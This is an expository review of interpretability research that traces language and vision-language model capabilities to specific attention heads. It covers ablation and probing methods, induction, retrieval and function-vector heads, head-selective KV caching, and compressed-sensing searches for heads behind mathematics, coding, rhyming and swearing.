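# Localising capabilities to attention heads in language and vision-language models

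## What an attention head is and how a capability is traced to one

In neural network research, localisation means trying to link a model's ability to particular parts of the model. The ability might be recalling a fact, adding two numbers or finding an object in a picture. In language models, researchers often look at attention heads, small units that copy information from one place in the text to another. Large models have a thousand or more of them. Many studies report that a given ability depends on a few per cent of the heads. Others find that an ability is spread across many heads, or that some heads compensate for others that a researcher has removed. Researchers on both sides mostly use the same measurements, so they disagree largely about what those measurements can show.

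### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is predicted to be more likely to come next.

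Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network. Neither overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention step as a plain sum. For GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, it looks like this:

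x → x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer and each h is the output of one head. Heads are appealing to study largely because their outputs are added together, so a researcher can remove one head's term and still run the rest of the network.

Two things determine a head's output: which tokens it reads, and what it copies from them. From the vector at each position the head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to that point, multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so that each token gets one number. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one. With only two tokens to read and scores of 2 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values using those weights, and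 an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. In symbols, leaving out that last step and taking all positions at once:

head(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the dimension of each key, and M is a mask that stops each position from reading later ones. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax weights make up the head's attention pattern.

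Only the heads move information between tokens, because the feed-forward network works on each position separately. But the feed-forward networks also contribute, so a list of heads never fully explains how a model does a task. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, where the missing last word is "Mary". The model could no longer do this when they removed every feed-forward network after the first layer, although removing any single one of those did little harm.

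Llama-3.1-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family, has 32 layers of 32 heads, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That gives 1,024 heads to choose from, so one per cent is about ten. The largest model in the family has 126 layers of 128 heads, or 16,128 in total.

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, each with its own queries, but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this arrangement, called grouped-query attention, to save time, because a model that is generating text has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens from memory at every step. On Google's T5-XXL model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1. Heads in a group still have their own queries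 and their own part of the output matrix, so they can read different tokens and write different things, and a researcher can still remove one head's output alone. But changing a key or value weight alters all four heads that share it. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on the weights themselves, adapts its procedure to each model family for this reason.

### How images reach the same heads

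A vision-language model converts a picture into vectors that a language model can process like text. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three components in Alibaba's widely studied model family: a vision encoder, a merger and a language model. The vision encoder, itself a transformer, cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. The merger, a small network, combines the vectors from each block of four neighbouring squares into one image token, a vector of the width that the language model uses. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 squares and 256 image tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that image tokens enter the language model's context like the embeddings of any other tokens. The same attention heads therefore process both image and text tokens.

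The smallest Qwen2.5-VL has 576 attention heads in its language model (36 layers of 16 heads) and another 512 in its vision encoder. A percentage of "the model's heads" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers counted.

Some newer models depart from this design. Qwen3-VL adds features from three depths of the vision encoder directly to the residual stream in the first three language-model layers, so visual information enters at several points (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In Qwen3.5-2B, only six of the 24 layers use full attention, as in the formula above (*ReLoop-UME*, 2026). The other 18 use linear attention, which needs less computation, and findings about ordinary heads may not carry over to them.

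### Scoring a head

An importance score is any number that represents how much a head matters for a task. Researchers calculate one in three main ways, which measure different things.

The easiest way to trace a capability to a head is to read the head's attention pattern. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues found heads that put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, which is a good hint, but not proof, that those heads supply the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions, and others in which removing the most-attended tokens often changed little.

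Another way to trace a capability to a head is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the head's output. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed the outputs of all heads to one classifier, trained it to predict which of eight functions a question required (such as spatial perception or arithmetic), and scored each head by its contribution to the prediction. An accurate probe shows that the outputs contain the information, but not that the model uses it, so Ma and colleagues then removed the high-scoring heads to test this.

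The most direct test is to remove the head, which is called ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a head's importance as the model's accuracy on a task minus its accuracy on the same task without the head. Removal is difficult to define because the later layers still need some input in place of the head's output.

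Zero ablation, which Bair and colleagues use, replaces the head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. They prefer mean ablation, which replaces the output with the head's average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies between those inputs, such as which name the head is passing on, and keeps whatever stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. If a head wrote the same vector on every input, mean ablation would change nothing, but zero ablation might break the model.

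Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a head's output, and inserts it into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the head carries something about the landmark. A head that only registers that a place name should come next behaves the same way in both runs, so the test doesn't detect it. Resampling therefore finds only what differs between the two prompts, which is an advantage when the prompts are well chosen. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also reports the argument that resampling is more realistic, because zeros and averages push the network into states too far from any that real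 inputs produce.

### Keeping heads and removing them

Researchers can test a selected set of heads in two ways. To measure faithfulness, they ablate all the other heads and see how much of the model's performance remains. To measure completeness, they ablate only the selected heads and see how much of the performance is lost.

It is easy to assume that a set which passes one test will pass the other. Take a model with just two heads, A and B, and a researcher who has selected A. What happens depends on how the heads combine:

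| | Keep only A | Remove only A | Remove A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | task works | task works | task fails |
| Both heads are needed | task fails | task fails | task fails |

In the upper row, A is perfectly faithful but entirely incomplete. A researcher who ablates the heads one at a time will see no effect from either and may conclude that neither matters. In the lower row, A is complete but not at all faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda treat these cases as OR and AND gates, respectively, and point out that real transformers contain both redundant heads working in parallel and heads that depend on the output of earlier ones.

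Wang and colleagues use a stricter form of completeness. They remove the same heads from the selected set and from the full model, and ask whether the two still perform alike, for every possible choice of heads to remove. Their own result shows how far the tests can diverge. They selected 26 heads for the Mary and John task and measured how far the logit for Mary exceeded the logit for John. The full model's average margin was 3.56, and the selected heads reached 87 per cent of it. Yet a search for awkward removals found some that left the selected set and the full model 3.09 apart. (The 26 heads are 18 per cent of GPT-2 small's 144. The paper's headline figure of 1.1 per cent counts pairs of a head and a token position.)

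### What "localised" can mean

The claim that arithmetic is localised to five heads can mean any of four things. The heads may be necessary, so that the model fails at arithmetic without them. They may be sufficient, so that the model can still do arithmetic when a researcher ablates everything else. They may be specific to arithmetic, so that removing them does not affect other abilities such as reading comprehension. Or the model may use the same heads for every sum, whether it is long or short, in digits or in words.

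None of these follows from the others, and later evidence often supports one but not another. Bair and colleagues found that removing as few as five heads could cut performance on a target task by up to 60 per cent with little damage to other tasks, which is good evidence that the heads were necessary and specific to the task. They were not sufficient, because the model did poorly when the task heads were kept and most of the others were removed. An average drop over a benchmark also does not show whether the same five heads mattered for each question.

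### The 2019 pruning studies

The dispute goes back to two papers from May 2019. The experiments in both were mainly on machine translation, using transformers in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. Both papers measured translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models with 48 encoder heads, eight in each of six layers. They traced each prediction back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed, and found that a few heads in each layer contributed most. Many of these had recognisable roles. Some attended almost always to the next or previous word, while others followed grammatical relations. The best head for linking a verb to its direct object was right 78 per cent of the time, against 41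 per cent for a guess based on position alone. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

They then pruned heads by multiplying each encoder head's output by an adjustable gate and training the encoder further with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered English–Russian translation by only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, an easier task, the model lost 0.25 BLEU with four heads left. The heads with recognisable roles tended to be pruned last, which is why the paper's subtitle says that specialised heads "do the heavy lifting".

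In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the outputs of attention heads to zero in trained models, without retraining them. In a large English–French model, they removed the 96 encoder self-attention heads one at a time. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. They also reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. This had little effect on translation quality for most layers, but BLEU fell by more than 13 points when they did it to the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder.

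Removing heads across the whole model hurt performance more. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each and removed the lowest-ranked first. They could remove about 20 per cent of heads from the translation model, and about 40 per cent from BERT, Google's text-classification model, before performance dropped sharply. Later accounts have inflated these figures. Kadem and Zheng, for example, credit the paper with showing that 70 to 90 per cent of BERT's heads can be removed with little loss of performance.

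Michel and colleagues also tested early on whether the same heads matter for different inputs. They repeated the single-head removals on a test set from another domain, and the effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5. This suggests that a head's importance is somewhat stable between datasets, though the test did not measure how it varies between individual sentences.

A difference in procedure probably explains much of the gap between keeping only ten of 48 heads and being able to remove no more than 20 per cent. Voita and colleagues let the encoder adapt as they removed heads, and heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track grammar as well. Their result shows that an encoder can learn to manage with ten heads, but not that the original was using only ten. Michel and colleagues tested the model without letting it adapt, and found that most heads had to stay, even though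 hardly any mattered individually.

Specialised and spare heads can also coexist. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified attention layer trained to find the one relevant token in a sequence. With H heads, F hidden features in the data, and modified versions of the softmax, about H − F heads could be removed without much loss, leaving roughly one head for each feature.

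## Induction, retrieval and function-vector heads in language models

Localisation is most convincing when researchers can both explain how a head works and show that removing it harms performance. Three kinds of head nearly meet this standard. Induction heads continue a sequence that has appeared before, retrieval heads copy needed facts from a long text, and function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates.

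### How an induction head continues a sequence

If a model reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it will probably continue with "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can produce this:

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the position after it. The residual stream at the first "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
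2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "cat". Its keys contain the information about preceding tokens, so the best match is the position after the first "cat", and the head attends to "sat".
3. The head copies what it reads there into the current position, which raises the logit for "sat".

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so Olsson and colleagues look for induction heads using a repeated string of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the attended token's logit.

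A one-layer model should not be able to form induction heads, because their keys need information from a neighbouring position and only an earlier attention layer can move it there. Olsson and colleagues found none in one-layer models, which also gained little from extra context. When they altered the architecture so that each key blended the current token's key with the previous token's, one-layer models learned to use context much better.

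"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured use of context by comparing a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. In models with two or more layers, this gap jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

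In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this gap. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, but in one model of that size they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, given invented lines such as "June grape: 1", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models too, but called the evidence preliminary and, for those models, mainly correlational.

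### Finding a needle in a long text

An induction head finds its target by matching the current token to an earlier occurrence. A model answering a question about a long document often cannot rely on such a match, because the answer may share few words with the question. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for the heads that retrieve the answer in models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families.

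Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model is asked a question whose answer appears only in one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long, unrelated text. One needle described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. They wrote three sets of needle, question and background text, and tested each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, for a total of 600 tests per model. They also checked by hand that the model could not answer the questions from information learned in training.

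A head earns credit for a token when two things happen together. The model is writing a token that belongs to the needle, and the position to which the head gives the most attention is that same token inside the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which this happens:

retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copies) / (tokens in the needle)

Suppose the needle is "the spare key hangs behind a blue clock in Leeds", and each of its ten words is one token. The word "clock" counts towards a head's score if the head's largest attention weight is on "clock" in the needle as the model writes that word. If the head matches every word except "in", when its largest weight is on the first token of the document, it scores 0.9 on this test. Wu and colleagues average each head's scores over all the tests and count it as a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1. About 3 to 6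 per cent of heads in each model qualified.

The score uses only the position of the largest attention weight. A head that puts 0.2 of its attention on the right token and less on every other token scores the same as a head that puts 0.99 there. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes to the residual stream. It only identifies candidate heads to test by removal.

### What happens when retrieval heads are missing

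For a 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. A version of Llama 2 7B trained on long texts scored 63.6 with its top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. They report that masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5 per cent of the total, brought the needle scores of all the models tested this way below 50, while masking 50 random heads did much less harm.

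The errors also fit the proposed mechanism. When some of the strongest retrieval heads were masked, models tended to recover only part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park. When more were masked, they made up an answer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Their sentences stayed fluent, so masking had not simply broken their ability to write. When unmasked models made up answers, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the document, which contained nothing useful to copy.

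The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct on more ordinary tasks. The first was extractive question answering, where the answer is in a supplied passage. They used recent news articles that the model could not have learned in training. The others were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts). The model either wrote out its reasoning first, known as chain-of-thought, or gave only an answer. All scores are out of 100:

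| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 retrieval heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
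| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.2 |

In the clearest result, on news, masking 100 random heads barely changed the score, while masking 100 retrieval heads lowered it by more than 20 points. The MMLU results also suggest that retrieval heads have a somewhat specific role, since masking them had little effect when the model answered from memory but a large effect when it had to work through its own written steps. In the failures Wu and colleagues examined, the model missed details in the question, such as the price of a pair of trousers, and made up replacements.

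The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Without written reasoning, the model got only 2.5 per cent of GSM8K problems right, so masking heads could hardly lower its score, and the lack of an effect means little. With written reasoning, masking 100 random heads more than halved the score. Retrieval heads clearly mattered more than average for these problems, but the model also needed many other heads.

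Wu and colleagues then compared retrieval scores between models. The correlations were 0.84 between Llama 2 7B and its long-text version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a larger model probably built from it. These high correlations show that retrieval heads persist through further training, including the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Every correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this could happen even if the families retrieve information in the same way, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and equivalent heads could be in different places.

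### Heads that carry the task

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve over a long text. The term more often refers to few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few worked examples and then a new case. A prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", and end with "big". In 2023 and 2024, two research groups found that a vector built from the outputs of certain heads can represent the task. This is called a function vector, and the heads are called function-vector heads. If a researcher adds the function vector for antonyms to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model still produces antonyms.

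Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head in two ways.

The induction score is computed only from a head's attention. Yin and Steinhardt fed each model 1,000 sequences, each made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At each token of the second copy, they measured how much attention the head gave to the token that had followed it in the first copy, and they averaged this over all the sequences.

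The function-vector score comes from an intervention. For a task such as antonyms, they first averaged a head's output over prompts with ten correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short", and ran the model on the spoiled prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by the average from the correct prompts. The score is the improvement:

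score of head a = f(spoiled prompt, a set to its task average) − f(spoiled prompt)

Here f is the model's score for the correct answer. A head does well if its average output helps the model recover a task that the examples no longer show.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score included none of the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related, and the top function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that removes many heads with high induction scores may therefore also remove function-vector heads.

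To control for this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They mean-ablated between 1 and 20 per cent of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks that weren't used for scoring. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of removing the two sets grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either set had about the same effect.

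However, on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although their lead shrank as models grew. The 2022 and 2025 results conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups used "in-context learning" for different abilities. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in three more models. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. In the two with unusual designs, one with layers added during training and one that runs some layers twice, induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

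Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of function-vector and induction scores was not quite even, so it does not establish that attention patterns are a poor guide to a head's importance. They computed the function-vector score by intervening on few-shot prompts, which is close to the outcome they went on to measure, but they computed the induction score from attention on random tokens. The retrieval score also relies on attention patterns, and it predicted the effects of masking well, probably because Wu and colleagues recorded it while the model was doing the task they cared about. A clear attention pattern on one kind of input is weak evidence that a head matters on another.

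The two kinds of head also seem to be linked during training. In Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads over more kinds of token.

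### How function-vector heads combine

A function can be localised to a small group of heads but distributed among them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a task in which every sum in the prompt is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model has to continue the pattern. The study traced the "add one" step to a group of heads that write to the residual stream at the equals sign. For each head, it measured how the head's output changed the logits of the ten digits, given each possible starting digit. Each head wrote a different piece of the "add one" function, and the pieces produced the right shift only when combined.

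Some heads in such a group suppress the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as A if the numbers add up to more than seven. The model had to label a fifth pair. Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the labels and used interventions to sort them into "writers", which support the correct label, and "cancellers", which suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type, each tested on 500 new prompts.

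In the smallest model, on one type of rule, removing the writer heads moved the balance between the right and wrong labels by −0.25 nats, and removing the canceller heads moved it by +0.29 nats. Removing both groups had almost no effect on the average balance, so a researcher who removed both and looked only at the average would have concluded that the heads were irrelevant.

The models performed poorly on these tasks, which limits how far the result generalises. The smallest model chose the right label 54.6 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and 61.4 per cent without the cancelling heads. These heads may matter less in models that do the tasks well. They may also help on other tasks, since one group of cancelling heads from the number task supported correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms.

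### Strong induction patterns and reliance on them

If induction heads help models learn from context, extra practice at copying might strengthen both the heads and that ability. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this on models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some models trained only on natural text, while others also saw snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. The probability that a snippet preceded a passage of text started at one half and fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size trained with the same amount of computation, so the snippets displaced some natural text and would help overall only if their benefit outweighed that loss.

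In the two smaller model sizes, the copying practice produced slightly more induction heads, and they appeared in earlier layers. It did not reliably improve few-shot performance. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking the next item in a series, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the simple tasks, as a percentage of each model's normal score:

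| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying practice: induction heads removed | With copying practice: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained on natural text more than the model given copying practice. Sabry and Belz conclude that copying practice produces more redundant induction heads, and that a mechanism can become more visible without the model depending on it more.

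Their general warning is sound, but the results support it unevenly. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17 per cent, which suggests that the measurements on that model are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order of the two models, with a net loss of 10.4 points for the one trained on natural text and 14.1 for the one given copying practice. At 1 billion the order holds, but the natural-text model, which relied more on its induction heads, also had the stronger induction pattern in its early layers. There is firmer evidence that the extra practice changed the heads of the smaller models without making those models better at learning from examples.

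### Systems that keep full attention for a few heads

Knowing which heads retrieve information can help engineers save memory. The KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, takes up more than 50 gigabytes for Llama 2 7B with a text of 100,000 tokens, according to Wu and colleagues. If only a few heads attend to distant text, the system can discard most of the cache for the others. Several systems from 2026 do this, and their accuracy on realistic tasks tests whether the localisation is correct.

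In *Full Attention Strikes Back*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built RTPurbo, a system based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They placed the same passage at the start and end of a long document and scored each head by how much it attended from the second copy to the first. They kept the full cache for the top 210 of 1,536 heads, which they describe as roughly 15 per cent. Every other head could read only the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. They then briefly trained the model to match its original outputs.

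RTPurbo scored 54.24 on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, against 53.80 for the original model. With texts of 64,000 tokens on RULER, a harder retrieval benchmark, it scored 85.49 against the original's 86.23. A version built on a reasoning model was also tested on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, where it and the original both scored 86.67 per cent.

RTPurbo involves retraining, so the model may have learned to work with fewer heads, as in the 2019 pruning work of Voita and colleagues. RazorAttention, an older method, avoids this problem because it restricts the heads without any training. Zhou and colleagues ran it with the same 15 per cent of heads, and it scored 52.98 on LongBench and 85.11 on RULER, so most of the long-range reading was already concentrated in those heads. On MuSiQue, however, the score fell from 38.30 to 29.15, which suggests that combining facts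 from several places depends on more heads than looking up a single fact.

The share of heads that a system can restrict also has a fairly sharp limit. Raising the share of heads with full access from 15 to 30 per cent barely improved results. Lowering it to 10 per cent reduced the score on one of the RULER retrieval tests only from 98.8 to 97.4, but cut the score on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro from 88.2 to 79.3, so a retrieval test alone would have made 10 per cent look nearly sufficient. The MMLU-Pro questions are short, but the model's written reasoning averages about 10,000 tokens, so the heads that lost full access were probably attending to earlier steps of that reasoning.

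These systems don't show that 15 per cent of heads can do the whole job. The restricted heads still process thousands of nearby tokens.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, replaced most of a model's attention heads with recurrent heads, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size summary and so struggle to recall exact details. To decide which attention heads to keep, they zeroed each one in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on a task of looking up values in a list.

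They explain the heads they were looking for with a mechanism much like induction. In a list of entries such as "scallops:50", a "gather" head collects the name and the number into the line break that ends the entry. An "aggregate" head later searches the line breaks for the requested name and retrieves the number.

Bick and colleagues kept 10 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. On five tasks that rely heavily on retrieval, the hybrid reached 95.0 per cent of the original's average score, compared with 49.2 per cent for a version with no attention heads. Keeping 40 heads raised this only to 95.4 per cent. On tasks that mostly test knowledge and common sense, the version without attention heads already matched the original. Keeping ten heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a similar result, 96.4 per cent. This is strong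 evidence that a model needs very little attention for retrieval if the rest of the network can adapt, though the caution about retraining applies here too.

Other systems find a similarly small group of heads, though the share varies. *RedKnot* (2026) classed 3.2 to 16.6 per cent of key-value heads in three models as global, meaning that their stored contents change noticeably when the preceding text changes. *HeadWiseKV* (2026) gave each head its own cache allowance and stayed close to full-cache accuracy on retrieval and remembering long conversations. The memory saved let the same hardware handle texts of up to 161,000 tokens, compared with 114,000 before.

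Sorting whole heads into two groups may still be too crude. *Distance-KV* (2026) found that a head's retrieval score can depend on how far away the needed text is, so a head may retrieve well at one distance but contribute little at another. Its method therefore uses both head and distance to decide what to keep in the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B with 128,000 tokens, it used 65.4 per cent less cache memory and generated text 1.66 times as fast.

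## Mathematics, coding and rhyming abilities that fail when five heads are removed

Copying a word or looking up a fact is a narrow operation, so it is not very surprising that it depends mostly on a few heads. School mathematics and programming are broader, because a model has to understand the question, plan several steps and carry them out. A study by Bair and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, is the most direct evidence that skills like these also depend on a few heads.

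The study tested four skills in six Llama and Qwen models trained to follow instructions. The mathematics tests were GSM8K and Arithmetic, which is a set of bare calculations. The coding tests were MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python problems. The rhyming and swearing tests were written for the study.

### Searching a thousand heads with a hundred tests

The simplest search removes each head in turn, keeps the one whose removal does the most damage, and starts again with that head gone. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5,120 evaluations (five rounds of 1,024). Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, can reconstruct a signal from far fewer measurements if most of the signal is zero. Bair and colleagues apply it to heads as follows:

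1. They pick a random set of heads, called a mask, and zero-ablate them. In the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B, each mask covered 2 per cent of the heads, or about 20.
2. They run the model on 100 questions and record its accuracy.
3. They repeat this with 100 to 400 masks, balanced so that each head is off about equally often.
4. They fit a Lasso regression, which predicts the accuracy from the list of removed heads. It gives each head a coefficient, an estimate of how much accuracy changes when that head is missing.
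5. They take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, remove all five, and test the model on the full benchmarks.

The Lasso chooses the coefficients x that minimise

(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of masks, yᵢ is the accuracy with mask i, β₀ is the estimated accuracy with no heads removed, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if mask i removes head j and 0 otherwise. The first term grows with the prediction error. The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the coefficients and pushes most of them to zero, so the method favours sparse answers by design.

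The method assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. Additivity means that removing several heads together lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

Take a model with four heads, A to D, that scores 80 per cent when intact. A researcher tries three masks:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
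| A and B | 80 | 0 |
| B and C | 40 | −40 |
| C and D | 40 | −40 |

Three measurements cannot determine four unknown numbers. The results fit C being worth −40 and the others nothing, but they also fit A being worth +40, B and D −40 each, and C nothing. The Lasso selects the first solution because the absolute values of its coefficients sum to 40, compared with 120 for the second. The penalty also shrinks the −40 slightly. If sparsity holds, the researcher has found the right head with three tests instead of four. The saving is much greater in a large model, because the number of masks required grows roughly with k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N is the total.

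If heads A and B are redundant, so that the score drops by, say, 40 points only when both are removed, no pair of additive coefficients can fit the result. The search would rarely test such a pair, though, because in the GSM8K search on Llama-3.1-8B each head was off in about two of the 100 masks. Any particular pair therefore had only about a 4 per cent chance of being off together in at least one mask. The method can find heads whose removal alone lowers the score, but it will usually miss heads that have a backup.

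### What the models lost

The table gives each model's average score on each skill over three runs, before and after Bair and colleagues removed the five heads they had found for that skill. The swearing score is the number of swear words in the model's answers, scaled so that the intact model scores 100.

| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | 32.2 → 25.3 | 41.6 → 8.9 | 100 → 27.0 |
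| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | 46.2 → 35.8 | 67.3 → 47.2 | 100 → 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | 58.4 → 46.7 | 65.5 → 47.2 | 100 → 20.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | 53.6 → 4.6 | 29.2 → 11.8 | 100 → 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | 37.6 → 2.7 | 38.9 → 11.2 | 100 → 38.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | 36.0 → 0.0 | 56.6 → 26.5 | 100 → 67.4 |

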